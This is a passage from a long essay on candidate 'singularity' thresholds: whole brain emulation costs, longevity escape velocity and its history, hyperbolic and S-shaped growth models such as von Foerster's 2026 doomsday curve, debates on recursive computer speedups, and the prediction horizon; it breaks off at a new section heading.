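In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain to take up to 17 years. It estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a cheaper method, attributed more than 95% of the total to this proofreading. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough. His estimate relies on a gel that swells the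 tissue until ordinary light microscopes can trace the neurons, proteins that mark each cell in its own colour, and AI that does most of the proofreading. Nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain.

Merkle greatly underestimated the microscope time needed to scan a human brain. His plan called for 3,000 microscope-years, while the LessWrong post estimates about 190,000 with today's electron microscopes, at a cost of around $100 billion. It estimates about $4 billion using swollen tissue and faster light microscopes. The post's figures are rough and were calculated with help from an AI model. They leave out the experiments needed to learn how neurons change over time.

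Gradual replacement is much further off. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second, while Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17 trillion readings a second. Scanning a dead brain will therefore almost certainly come first, and believers in body identity regard that method as fatal.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports an estimate that full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish are three to eight years away. Schons finds it plausible that people alive today will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

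At 2026 prices, such an upload would be far too expensive for Hanson's economy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly for their memory, and cost $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed. The model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before starting the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to take 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds. The first upload might therefore already run faster than a human, though nowhere near Moravec's factor of a thousand.

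An hour of the upload's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a highly paid human. If computing costs halve every two years, the upload's cost will fall to the human's between about 2037 and 2042. If the first upload came after that, it would be cheaper than such a worker from the start, and the transition would be sudden, as Hanson feared it would be if uploads came late.

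But the comparison with a human wage assumes that AI is not already doing the work. The LessWrong post predicts that AI will be far cheaper than uploads at almost any mental task. By the time an uploaded lawyer costs less than a human one, the price of legal work may depend on the cost of AI, and investors would have little reason to pay for copies.

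## Life expectancy that grows faster than people age

Many of the futurists interested in uploading minds out of ageing bodies also hoped that medicine would make this unnecessary by repairing the body faster than it wears out. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which this begins, usually defined as when each year of medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. Someone who could expect to live 30 more years could then still expect at least 30 more a year later.

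### The arithmetic of remaining years

This definition is slightly stricter than necessary. Even without medical progress, a person's remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year for each year they survive, because the earlier average included people who died during that year. If m is the yearly death rate at a person's age and e is their remaining life expectancy in years, then e falls by about 1 − m × e over the year. Medicine is at escape velocity for as long as progress cancels this fall.

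Take an illustrative population in which the death rate is 0.3% a year at age 50 and rises by 10% with each further year of age:

| | Aged 50 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 0.3% a year | 5.2% a year |
| Remaining life expectancy | 31.5 years | 9.2 years |
| The same a year later, without progress | 30.6 years | 8.7 years |
| What a year's progress must add | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Remaining life expectancy if progress continues at exactly this rate for ever | About 330 years | About 19 years |

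If death rates at every age fall by about 9% a year, next year's 81-year-olds face the same risk of death as this year's 80-year-olds, so growing a year older no longer makes death more likely. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made this argument in *Escape Velocity* (2004), using a 10% difference in death rates between consecutive ages, his figure for the ages at which most people die. He called the required rate of decline "actuarial escape velocity".

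The bottom row shows that the threshold helps the young far more than the old, because it freezes a person's risk of dying at its present level, which is already high by age 80. De Grey concluded from this that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

News reports usually give life expectancy at birth, not the number of years a person can expect to live from their current age. If doctors saved one more baby in every hundred, life expectancy at birth would rise by about 0.8 years, but the expected remaining years of a 50-year-old or an 80-year-old would not change. Life expectancy at birth is also calculated by applying today's death rates to every age a baby will reach, so it leaves out all future progress.

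*Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that the highest national life expectancy at birth had risen by three months a year for 150 years. *The Methuselarity*, a 2009 post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, put the current rise at one year every five years, or 20% of the rate needed for escape velocity. Death rates falling by 2% a year would produce a rise of about that size in the illustrative population.

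### From Campbell to Kurzweil

John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, described the idea in an April 1949 editorial, before it had its name. *John W. Campbell, Editor of Astounding Science Fiction, Described Actuarial Escape Velocity*, on Fight Aging!, reprints the editorial. Campbell expected medicine to add perhaps 30 years to active life, which might give researchers time to add another 40, and so on, in "a series of little extensions".

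Campbell defined his threshold by a date of birth rather than a rate of progress. He wrote that at some point a child must be born who will be just past maturity when the techniques are good enough, and who can then live practically for ever. This birth would come forty years or more before doctors perfected the techniques, so nobody could identify it until long afterwards. Campbell guessed that the child had already been born.

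The novelist Robert Anton Wilson made the same argument with numbers in *Next Stop, Immortality* (1978). Insurance tables gave Americans in their forties about 30 more years, until 2008. Wilson assumed that people would soon live to 140, a forecast he considered conservative. His readers in their forties would then survive until 2078, and by that time, he argued, further breakthroughs would surely have come.

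Wilson also collected more ambitious predictions. In two 1969 polls, scientists predicted that ageing would be controlled between 1993 and 2017, and one Berkeley researcher expected lifespans of 400 years or more by the 1990s. None of these predictions came true. Wilson was 46 when the article appeared and died in January 2007, a year before the insurers' date. His reasoning about later breakthroughs was never tested because the first breakthrough did not happen.

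In *The Last Mortal Generation*, Broderick (1999) treated the threshold as a boundary between generations. He argued that science was close to offering a real prospect of physical immortality. In *as others see us*, Broderick (2000) forwarded to a mailing list a review that quotes the book as saying its readers might be "the last humans in history doomed to perish" because nothing could be done. This boundary would be blurred in practice, since people of the same age would differ in health and access to treatment.

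Accounts differ on who first thought of escape velocity. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview with David Gobel of the Methuselah Foundation* credits Gobel, an American entrepreneur who co-founded that charity for longevity research. The Methuselah Foundation itself calls him only "one of the first people to publicly discuss" it. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) says de Grey coined "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, but his paper of that year used "actuarial escape velocity", and he says he first used "escape velocity" in print in 2002. Campbell's editorial had already described the idea, so the dispute can only be about the name.

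Kurzweil gave the idea its largest audience. In their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage*, he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to prolong their lives in three stages, which they called bridges. Diet, exercise and existing medicine would keep readers alive until biotechnology could extend their lives further, and biotechnology would sustain them until tiny medical robots could repair their cells.

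### The Methuselarity

De Grey had worked in AI before turning to biology, and he advised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with making superhuman AI safe. In a talk at the institute's 2006 conference, he called escape velocity less dramatic and less unusual than the singularity, but more likely (de Grey, 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*).

In 2009 de Grey named the event the "Methuselarity", after the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. He said in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009) that somebody else had suggested the name. Although it sounds like "singularity", de Grey used it to mark a difference between the two events. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement speeds up the next, whereas the rate at which medicine has to improve falls after the Methuselarity.

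In a simplified example, suppose the damage of ageing becomes dangerous once a person has 80 years' worth of it. If doctors can remove half of the types of damage, the rest builds up at half the speed and becomes dangerous at 160. If they can remove three quarters, the danger comes at 320. Patients therefore need the second improvement by the age of 160 and the next by 320, so each one can take longer than the last. With the programmer Chris Phoenix, de Grey calculated that the share of damage beyond repair would at first have to halve about every 40 years, and more slowly after that. De Grey (2007) reports this in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract from his book *Ending Aging*.

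De Grey came closest to merging the two events when the website Edge asked scientists what would change everything. In his answer, *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, de Grey (2009) named self-improving AI, assemblers and escape velocity as three developments that would each hasten the others, and wrote that any of them "could be 'the one'", or none. But he was choosing the most momentous event rather than defining the singularity. According to Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*, he could not see how the version of the singularity beyond which nobody can predict events could happen without self-improving computers.

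Others also distinguished life extension from the singularity. Kurzweil reserved the word "singularity" for his 2045 milestone, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him describing it as a merger of people with AI. The futurist Michael Anissimov, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*, thought that life extension had very little, if anything, to do with the singularity. The phrase "longevity singularity" appears in the title of Amor Mundi's *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008), but that blog post attacked the idea.

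None of the leading advocates of longevity escape velocity called it the singularity. They treated it as a related event that superhuman AI might bring about, and that might keep people alive long enough to see superhuman AI. It belongs among the candidate thresholds mainly because the same people were waiting for both.

### Whose life expectancy, and for how long

Escape velocity has an exact criterion, but the date it is reached depends on whose remaining years are counted. Both age, as the example showed, and money make a difference. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, by 2014 the richest 1% of American women were living 10 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the richest men almost 15 years longer than the poorest.

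Gains in life expectancy also vary by place. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* estimates that in some states people born in 2000 will live over 30 years longer than those born there in 1900, but that the gain for women in parts of the South is less than two years. A billionaire in California might therefore pass the threshold decades before a farm worker in Mississippi.

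A brief rise in life expectancy of more than one year per year is not enough to reach escape velocity either. American life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022 because fewer people died of COVID-19 than the year before. Most of the rise only made up for earlier losses, and it did not permanently improve anyone's prospects.

The threshold is easier to detect than Campbell feared, though. If death rates at every age fell by 9% a year, then after ten years an 80-year-old would be about 60% less likely to die within the year than an 80-year-old is today, a change statisticians would easily detect. A forecaster could also make a prediction for a specific population and period, such as that Japanese people born in 1970 will have the same remaining life expectancy in 2045 as they had in 2035. If correct, this prediction would show only that progress had been fast enough for those ten years.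 Whether those people had escaped ageing would depend on the following decades, since a long slowdown could undo it.

De Grey argued in *Ending Aging* that a slowdown in medical progress need not prevent escape from ageing, because earlier fast improvement can make up for it. Only the average rate has to stay above the threshold. This makes escape less fragile but harder to date, because nobody can know the average until the slow periods are over.

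De Grey also expected social upheaval to begin well before escape velocity, after a successful experiment on mice. In the 2004 paper, he described taking mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two thirds of their normal lifespan and tripling the time they had left. He predicted that the announcement would cause "pandemonium", as people avoided dangerous jobs and spent far more on medical care in the hope of living until the treatments reached humans. This event is much better defined than escape velocity, because a laboratory could report it on a particular day. De Grey thought it had a high probability of happening within ten years if researchers received about $100 million a year. As of December 2026, no laboratory is known to have done it.

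### Buying time with imperfect treatments

De Grey argued that medicine could reach escape velocity even if it was nowhere near a cure for ageing. He compared ageing to rubbish in a house, which does no harm as long as somebody takes it out often enough, and proposed treatments that would remove damage from the body without changing how the body works.

De Grey's example starts with people aged 60 who receive the first such treatments in 2031. The treatments remove the kinds of damage that are easy to repair and make the patients biologically about 20 years younger. By 2051 they are 80, but biologically 60 again. The same treatment would now do much less for them, because they carry 80 years' worth of the difficult damage and only 20 of the easy kind. It might take off ten years, and the next round fewer still, so repeating it would soon fail to offset ageing. But researchers have had 20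 years to improve the treatments, and de Grey thought the improved versions would very probably make the patients biologically 40 again.

The same plan would fail in mice. A mouse given two extra years would need better treatments within those two years, and researchers cannot work that fast. So although doubling remaining life should be easier in mice than in humans, de Grey thought multiplying it by thirty would be easier in humans.

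De Grey supported this with the history of flight. Engineers failed for centuries to build a flying machine, but Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic only 24 years after the Wright brothers succeeded. The first commercial jet followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. He argued that basic breakthroughs are unpredictable, while refinements come at a fairly steady pace. Airliners have hardly become faster since Concorde, but he put this down to a lack of interest, which he did not expect to be a problem with ageing.

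The history of antibiotics is less encouraging. Drug companies found many new classes in the two decades after penicillin, then very few, even though bacteria were becoming resistant and people still badly wanted new drugs. De Grey's argument also applies only once there is a treatment that gives middle-aged people 20 or 30 more healthy years. He makes a reasonable case that a second such treatment would follow, but his argument offers little basis for predicting when the first will come.

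### The trend and the dates near 2030

Measured gains in life expectancy are shrinking, which moves them further from this threshold. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that improvement slowed in almost all of them. Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging* puts the average rise in life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations at six and a half years since 1990, or between a fifth and a quarter of a year annually.

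In their 2024 paper, they called "radical life extension" implausible in this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. They defined the term as a rise in life expectancy of only about 0.3 years a year, less than a third of what escape velocity requires. Further gains are also getting harder. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports their calculation that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates 20.3% lower, about twice de Grey's rule of thumb, while raising men's from 82 to 83 would require rates 9.5% lower.

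De Grey accepted the data but objected to the title, which declared radical life extension implausible. He said that the study showed life expectancy would rise little further without a breakthrough against ageing, but that it gave no reason to think a breakthrough would not happen. He was right that records of past deaths can reveal a limit under present medicine but not whether new medicine could break it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* makes the same point. The records do, however, rule out the idea that existing trends are leading towards escape velocity.

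Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries, which comes closer to how long people actually live. For those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods put the rise at between 0.22 and 0.29 years, with no birth year reaching an average lifespan of 100.

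This weakens de Grey's argument less than it seems to. More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, who now die so rarely that preventing more of their deaths would add little to life expectancy. In Switzerland, slower improvement after the age of 60 accounted for only 5% of the slowdown. But escape velocity depends on the improvements after 60, and these had never been large, at about a tenth of a year per birth year.

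Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19, the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. The longest-lived tenth of regions gained 77 days a year for men and 44 for women during the 2010s, which suggests that Europeans have not reached a limit. Even in those regions, life expectancy rose by only about a fifth of a year per calendar year for men and an eighth for women.

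Kurzweil nevertheless expects escape velocity by 2032. Sözcü's *İnsanlar artık yaşlanmayacak*, a Turkish newspaper report of April 2026, still gave his earlier date of 2029. Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?* reports his estimate that medical progress already gives people back about five months (roughly 150 days) for every year they live. That is three to four times the average gain in Western Europe just before the pandemic. He may be counting treatments that have not yet affected death rates, since a new drug can take a decade or more to do so.

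His case depends on AI. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes him as predicting that by 2030 computers will generate millions of possible treatments for every problem and test them on "simulated humans". AI is already much better at research than most people expected when de Grey wrote in 2004, so past death rates are not enough reason to dismiss his prediction. But nobody yet has a simulation of the human body good enough to replace a trial, and testing whether a treatment lengthens life takes years. As Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* points out, most current work is on cells, animals or small groups of patients, and much of it concerns particular diseases of old age.

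De Grey has been more cautious and more consistent. In 2004 he thought effective treatments were at least 25 years away and might take 100. In 2006 he estimated a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 to 30 years (2031 to 2036), provided that research was well funded for the first ten years.

Even if Kurzweil is right, Campbell's guess may be wrong. A child born in the month of his editorial will be 83 in 2032. In the illustrative population, if death rates fall at exactly the threshold rate from then on, that person can expect to live about 14 more years.

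## A special point on the curve of progress

Every threshold described so far is a specific thing that people might build or achieve. Some futurists tried to date the singularity without knowing what that thing would be. They plotted a measure of progress against time, looked for an equation that fitted it, and asked whether the curve had a special point. The answer depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress.

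### Three kinds of growth

Let x be any growing quantity, such as the world's population or the speed of computers, and let dx/dt be its growth per year.

| Curve | Equation | Special point |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | None |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | The date at which x becomes infinite |
| S-curve | dx/dt = rx(K − x) | The inflexion point, where x = K/2 |

On an exponential curve, a quantity grows twice as fast when it is twice as large. Every doubling therefore takes the same amount of time, and no point on the curve is special.

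On a hyperbolic curve, a quantity that is twice as large grows four times as fast. The easiest way to see the result is to follow 1/x instead of x:

d(1/x)/dt = −(1/x²) × dx/dt = −(1/x²) × kx² = −k

So 1/x falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at a date T, when x becomes infinite. Before then, x = 1/(k(T − t)), and each doubling takes half the time that remains. With 100 years to go, x doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5.

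Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that x reaches infinity at a definite date if its growth rate is proportional to any power of x above 1, not only 2. A power of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth.

An S-curve starts out looking exponential, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The yearly increase is largest halfway up, at the inflexion point. In the Extropian FAQ, Krieger and colleagues identified this point as the singularity. They reasoned that a technology such as agriculture supports more people, who then invent the next technology sooner. But they argued that progress must eventually run into physical limits such as the speed of light, so there must be one time in history when it is fastest.

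Without the limits, that feedback produces hyperbolic growth. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, and population grows to whatever level technology can support. The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, so dx/dt = kx², where x is population.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

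The best-known hyperbola appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, argued that human populations differ from those of fruit flies in a bottle. Flies compete, so crowding slows their growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

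N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

The exponent is almost exactly 1, the value for a pure hyperbola. The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The paper predicted that technology would keep up, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster meant this. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face against angry letters, and never wrote about human population again. His files show that in an earlier plan for the paper, humanity would "choke".

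The equation did well for three decades:

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population fell behind the curve in about 1993. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Doomsday passed without incident, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reported.

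The trend began to fail almost as soon as the paper came out. The Slovene news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster's picture was correct at exactly the moment it stopped being correct. The percentage growth of world population reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, although nobody knew it at the time.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives good reason to doubt that von Foerster's date was as robust as he and his students thought. They had calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko fitted data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that growth before about 1700 followed a much slower curve, which becomes infinite in the year 3130. Only the data from 1700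 to 2000 give a date near von Foerster's, 2030, so a forecaster in 1700 with perfect data would have been wrong by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the faster growth after 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

The economist Javier Birchenall makes the same criticism in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He argues that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster had turned a temporary demographic change into a timeless law.

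Yakovenko's replacement curve may not fit the data for much longer. When he plotted 1/N against time, where N is world population, the points followed a straight line towards zero until 2000 and then bent away from that line. He fitted the bend with a curve on which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The usual estimate for 2026 is already about 8.3 billion, though the World Bank figures he used run slightly lower. The United Nations expects the peak in the 2080s.

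### Speed, share prices and milestones

The top speed of human travel, like population, had once seemed to be heading for infinity. In the October 1997 exchange with Yudkowsky, Finney recalled that in 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extrapolated this speed and found that it would become infinite in 1982. The crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 km/h in May 1969, and by 1982 nobody had gone faster. Finney added that anyone who extended such curves from about 1970 would have predicted that people would reach Jupiter by 2000.

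Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the method to more data. They found that population, world economic output and several share indices had all grown faster than exponentially, and that the curves were compatible with a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They argued that in physics a singularity in an equation often marks an abrupt change of regime, and they thought humanity was approaching such a change, not that anything would become infinite.

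They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their figures. To explain this, they compared history to a coin spinning to rest on a table. In theory the coin turns infinitely many times before it stops, but in practice friction halts it slightly early. The comparison is difficult to test as an account of history because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support it.

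The date was also less certain than the ten-year margin suggests. Their simplest equation put the singularity in population at 2078, and adding oscillations to the curve moved it to 2056. They also predicted that the Dow Jones index of American shares would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to treat these figures with great caution. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it has remained far below 100,000.

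In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He collected thirteen lists of milestones since the Big Bang, measured change by how closely the milestones followed one another, and found that an S-curve fitted better than an exponential. The curve also implied that the universe was about halfway through its life.

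Krieger and colleagues describe a similar exercise with a different result. If one scores historical events by importance and keeps those above a cut-off, the events cluster towards the present, and the best fit is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the near future. They add that the clustering could be selection bias, since people know far more about recent events. The same objection applies to Modis. People in the year 3000 will list different milestones, so the data cannot show whether the peak is ahead or has just passed.

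In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Chislenko explained such forecasts more generally. He recalled that futurists had first tracked population. When its growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought this natural, because a quantity "just about to peak" has the hottest trend, and all of history then looks like preparation for its explosion. He had once made a similar extrapolation with his son, working out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

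If Chislenko is right, a good fit is poor evidence that a trend will last, because people choose which trend to fit after it has become impressive. But we can't use his rule to predict when the currently favoured trend will slow down. Computing power per dollar was still growing fast more than 25 years after he wrote.

### The Spike

Damien Broderick gave the idea its most popular image in his 1997 book *The Spike*. On a graph of progress against time, the line runs almost flat for most of history and then shoots up. He expected the steep rise around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020.

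However, Broderick described the curve as exponential, and an exponential has no point where the spike begins. If a quantity doubles every two years, the last ten years of its graph contain five doublings and account for 31/32 of the final height, or about 97%. This holds whether the graph ends in 1950, 2026 or 2100.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in 2006 and reposted it twenty years later. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* discusses a chart by Kurzweil in which major events come closer and closer together. The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be happening now. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

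By this argument, the Spike cannot be dated unless someone adds a criterion other than steepness. The argument does not apply to a hyperbola, because the date at which the curve reaches infinity stays the same as the observer approaches it. Von Foerster in 1960 and Yakovenko in 2025 got dates only four years apart. The argument also does not apply to Kurzweil's date of 2045, which came from comparing computers with brains.

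In 1998, Peter McCluskey valued the idea of a singularity because it jolted people into expecting an S-curve instead of steady change. But he worried that the word's mathematical sense encouraged people with apocalyptic tastes to make the opposite mistake and imagine a vertical step, and he hoped it was not too late to rename the idea.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The population curves were based on data, but Yudkowsky derived an infinity from a mechanism in which computers design faster computers, so each doubling of speed takes less time than the last. In "Staring into the Singularity", he supposed that computers would match human researchers in about 2035. Four years of such doublings would then make computing power infinite in about 2039.

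The series is hyperbolic growth in steps. The rate of improvement depends on the speed of the computers in two ways. A given percentage gain is larger on a faster machine, and the designers run on those machines, so they work faster too. If they could use every small improvement at once, instead of waiting for each doubling, their speed would become infinite after 2.9 years. The scenario soon becomes physically absurd, since the 31st doubling would take about 0.06 seconds.

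Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he argued against it. In his post of 18 September 1998, among those by Finney and colleagues, he considered two versions. In the first, the doubling time of computer hardware depends on all the thinking done by humanity and its computers. But the number of people had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time had not shrunk to match. In the second, it depends only on the thinking done by hardware researchers. Their number had also risen over the previous half-century without a proportionate effect, and Hanson did not believe that doubling it the next year would halve the doubling time.

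In his comment for the 1998 discussion, he gives a likely reason. People make the easiest improvements first. Students get better at learning, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then slowly. Computers had made engineers much "smarter", but chips had kept improving at the same pace because the engineers' design problems had become harder.

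Chess shows the same pattern. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs over more than thirty years. Computing power and the programs' efficiency both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in a straight line.

How much harder the work must get to prevent an infinity is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the work that went into the one before:

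| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Computing power becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| The same | After 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | After 8 years |
| 1.9 times as much | After 40 years |
| Twice as much | Never: a doubling every two years for ever |
| More than twice as much | Never: each doubling takes longer than the last |

Hanson's evidence shows that the multiple is greater than one, but not that it is as high as two. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that keeping chips improving at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that means each took only about 15% more work than the one before. On those figures, Yudkowsky's series would still reach infinity in under five years.

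The weaker assumption is that thinking is the only part of the job that takes time. Faster researchers would still have to wait for factories and experiments. If each doubling includes even one month that nobody can shorten, doublings cannot come more than once a month. Growth then settles into an exponential, which never reaches infinity and has no special date, though it would still be more than four-thousandfold every year.

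Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He said the situation it described was implausible because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have the same abilities as people. He also called it pessimistic because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were better rather than faster. His real claim was that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone.

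That is a fair defence of the essay, but it gives up the date and leaves open which curve the feedback produces. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil also starts with feedback, in which the speed of computation is proportional to the world's knowledge and knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computation. These assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth. He thought the real trend was faster, because the doubling time had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to one by its end. But even a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially has a finite value on every date.

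Yudkowsky later moved closer to Hanson's view of existing chip companies. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the slower computers or seventeen with the faster ones, because computing power was not holding the engineers back.

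### Seeing the peak before it passes

An inflexion point avoids the problem of infinity because it could happen, but it is difficult to recognise early enough to be useful.

A true S-curve gives warning of its inflexion point. Dividing its equation by x shows that the percentage growth rate is r(K − x), which falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the inflexion point. The yearly increase keeps rising until then. World population behaved somewhat like this. Its percentage growth peaked in the 1960s, but the number of people added each year went on rising until about 1990, so the first decline gave some 25 years' notice of the second.

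Technology is a harder case because a fall in percentage growth may be only a pause. A new method can start its own S-curve as the old one flattens, which Kurzweil thought had happened repeatedly in computing. The date also depends on the height of the ceiling, which nobody knows. For something that initially grows by 3% a year, raising the assumed ceiling tenfold delays the inflexion point by 77 years. "Technological progress" also has no unit, so someone must choose a measure before the FAQ's singularity can be found on an actual graph.

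Economic output is the obvious measure of progress, and economists have looked for signs of acceleration in it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus identified trends that should appear if computers were beginning to replace other inputs on a large scale. For example, productivity growth should accelerate, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. He found that capital's share had risen slowly but productivity growth had not accelerated, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

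In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman added random shocks to a hyperbolic equation and fitted it to 12,000 years of world output. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, close to Johansen and Sornette's 2052. Roodman did not treat this as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than his model predicted. World output rose by more than 5% a year in the 1960s, but by only about 3% in the 2010s.

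*1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes the break to a change in population growth. For most of history, better technology led to more people, who produced more ideas and so better technology. Around 1960 people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and this feedback loop stopped. Alexander suggests that AI could restore it by turning money directly into researchers, without the wait for children to grow up.

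That would be a real reason for hyperbolic growth to return, but as of 2025 it had not shown up in world output, which was still growing at about 3% a year. The yearly increase is nonetheless larger in absolute terms than in the 1960s, when a much smaller economy grew at about 5%. This pattern fits an S-curve that has not yet reached its inflexion point, but it also fits an exponential that has settled at a lower rate.

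## The limit of what people can predict

A growth curve can at best show how much progress people will make, not what life will be like afterwards. Some futurists therefore placed the singularity at the prediction horizon, the point beyond which a given observer can no longer make useful forecasts. Anders Sandberg, who also called it the Wall, described it as the date after which events get too weird for people to predict or understand much of them.

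Predicting something and understanding it are different abilities, but writers on the singularity often ran them together. When they called the future "unknowable", they could have meant any of three claims:

- *Ignorance*: people do not know what will follow, but might find out if they studied the question.
- *Unpredictability*: people cannot know what will follow, however hard they study.
- *Incomprehensibility*: people could not understand what follows even if someone explained it to them.

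An event can be unpredictable and still easy to understand. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny cause decides a large outcome. His examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets fire to a forest. Nobody can say exactly when the rock will fall, but anyone can understand what happened afterward. People and animals can also predict things they don't understand. A dog may expect its owner home at six without understanding the owner's work as an accountant.

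Vinge moved between these claims, and his phrase "completely unknowable" fits all three. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More interprets him as meaning a point after which people "cannot conceive of life", which is closest to the claim of incomprehensibility.

### The goldfish argument

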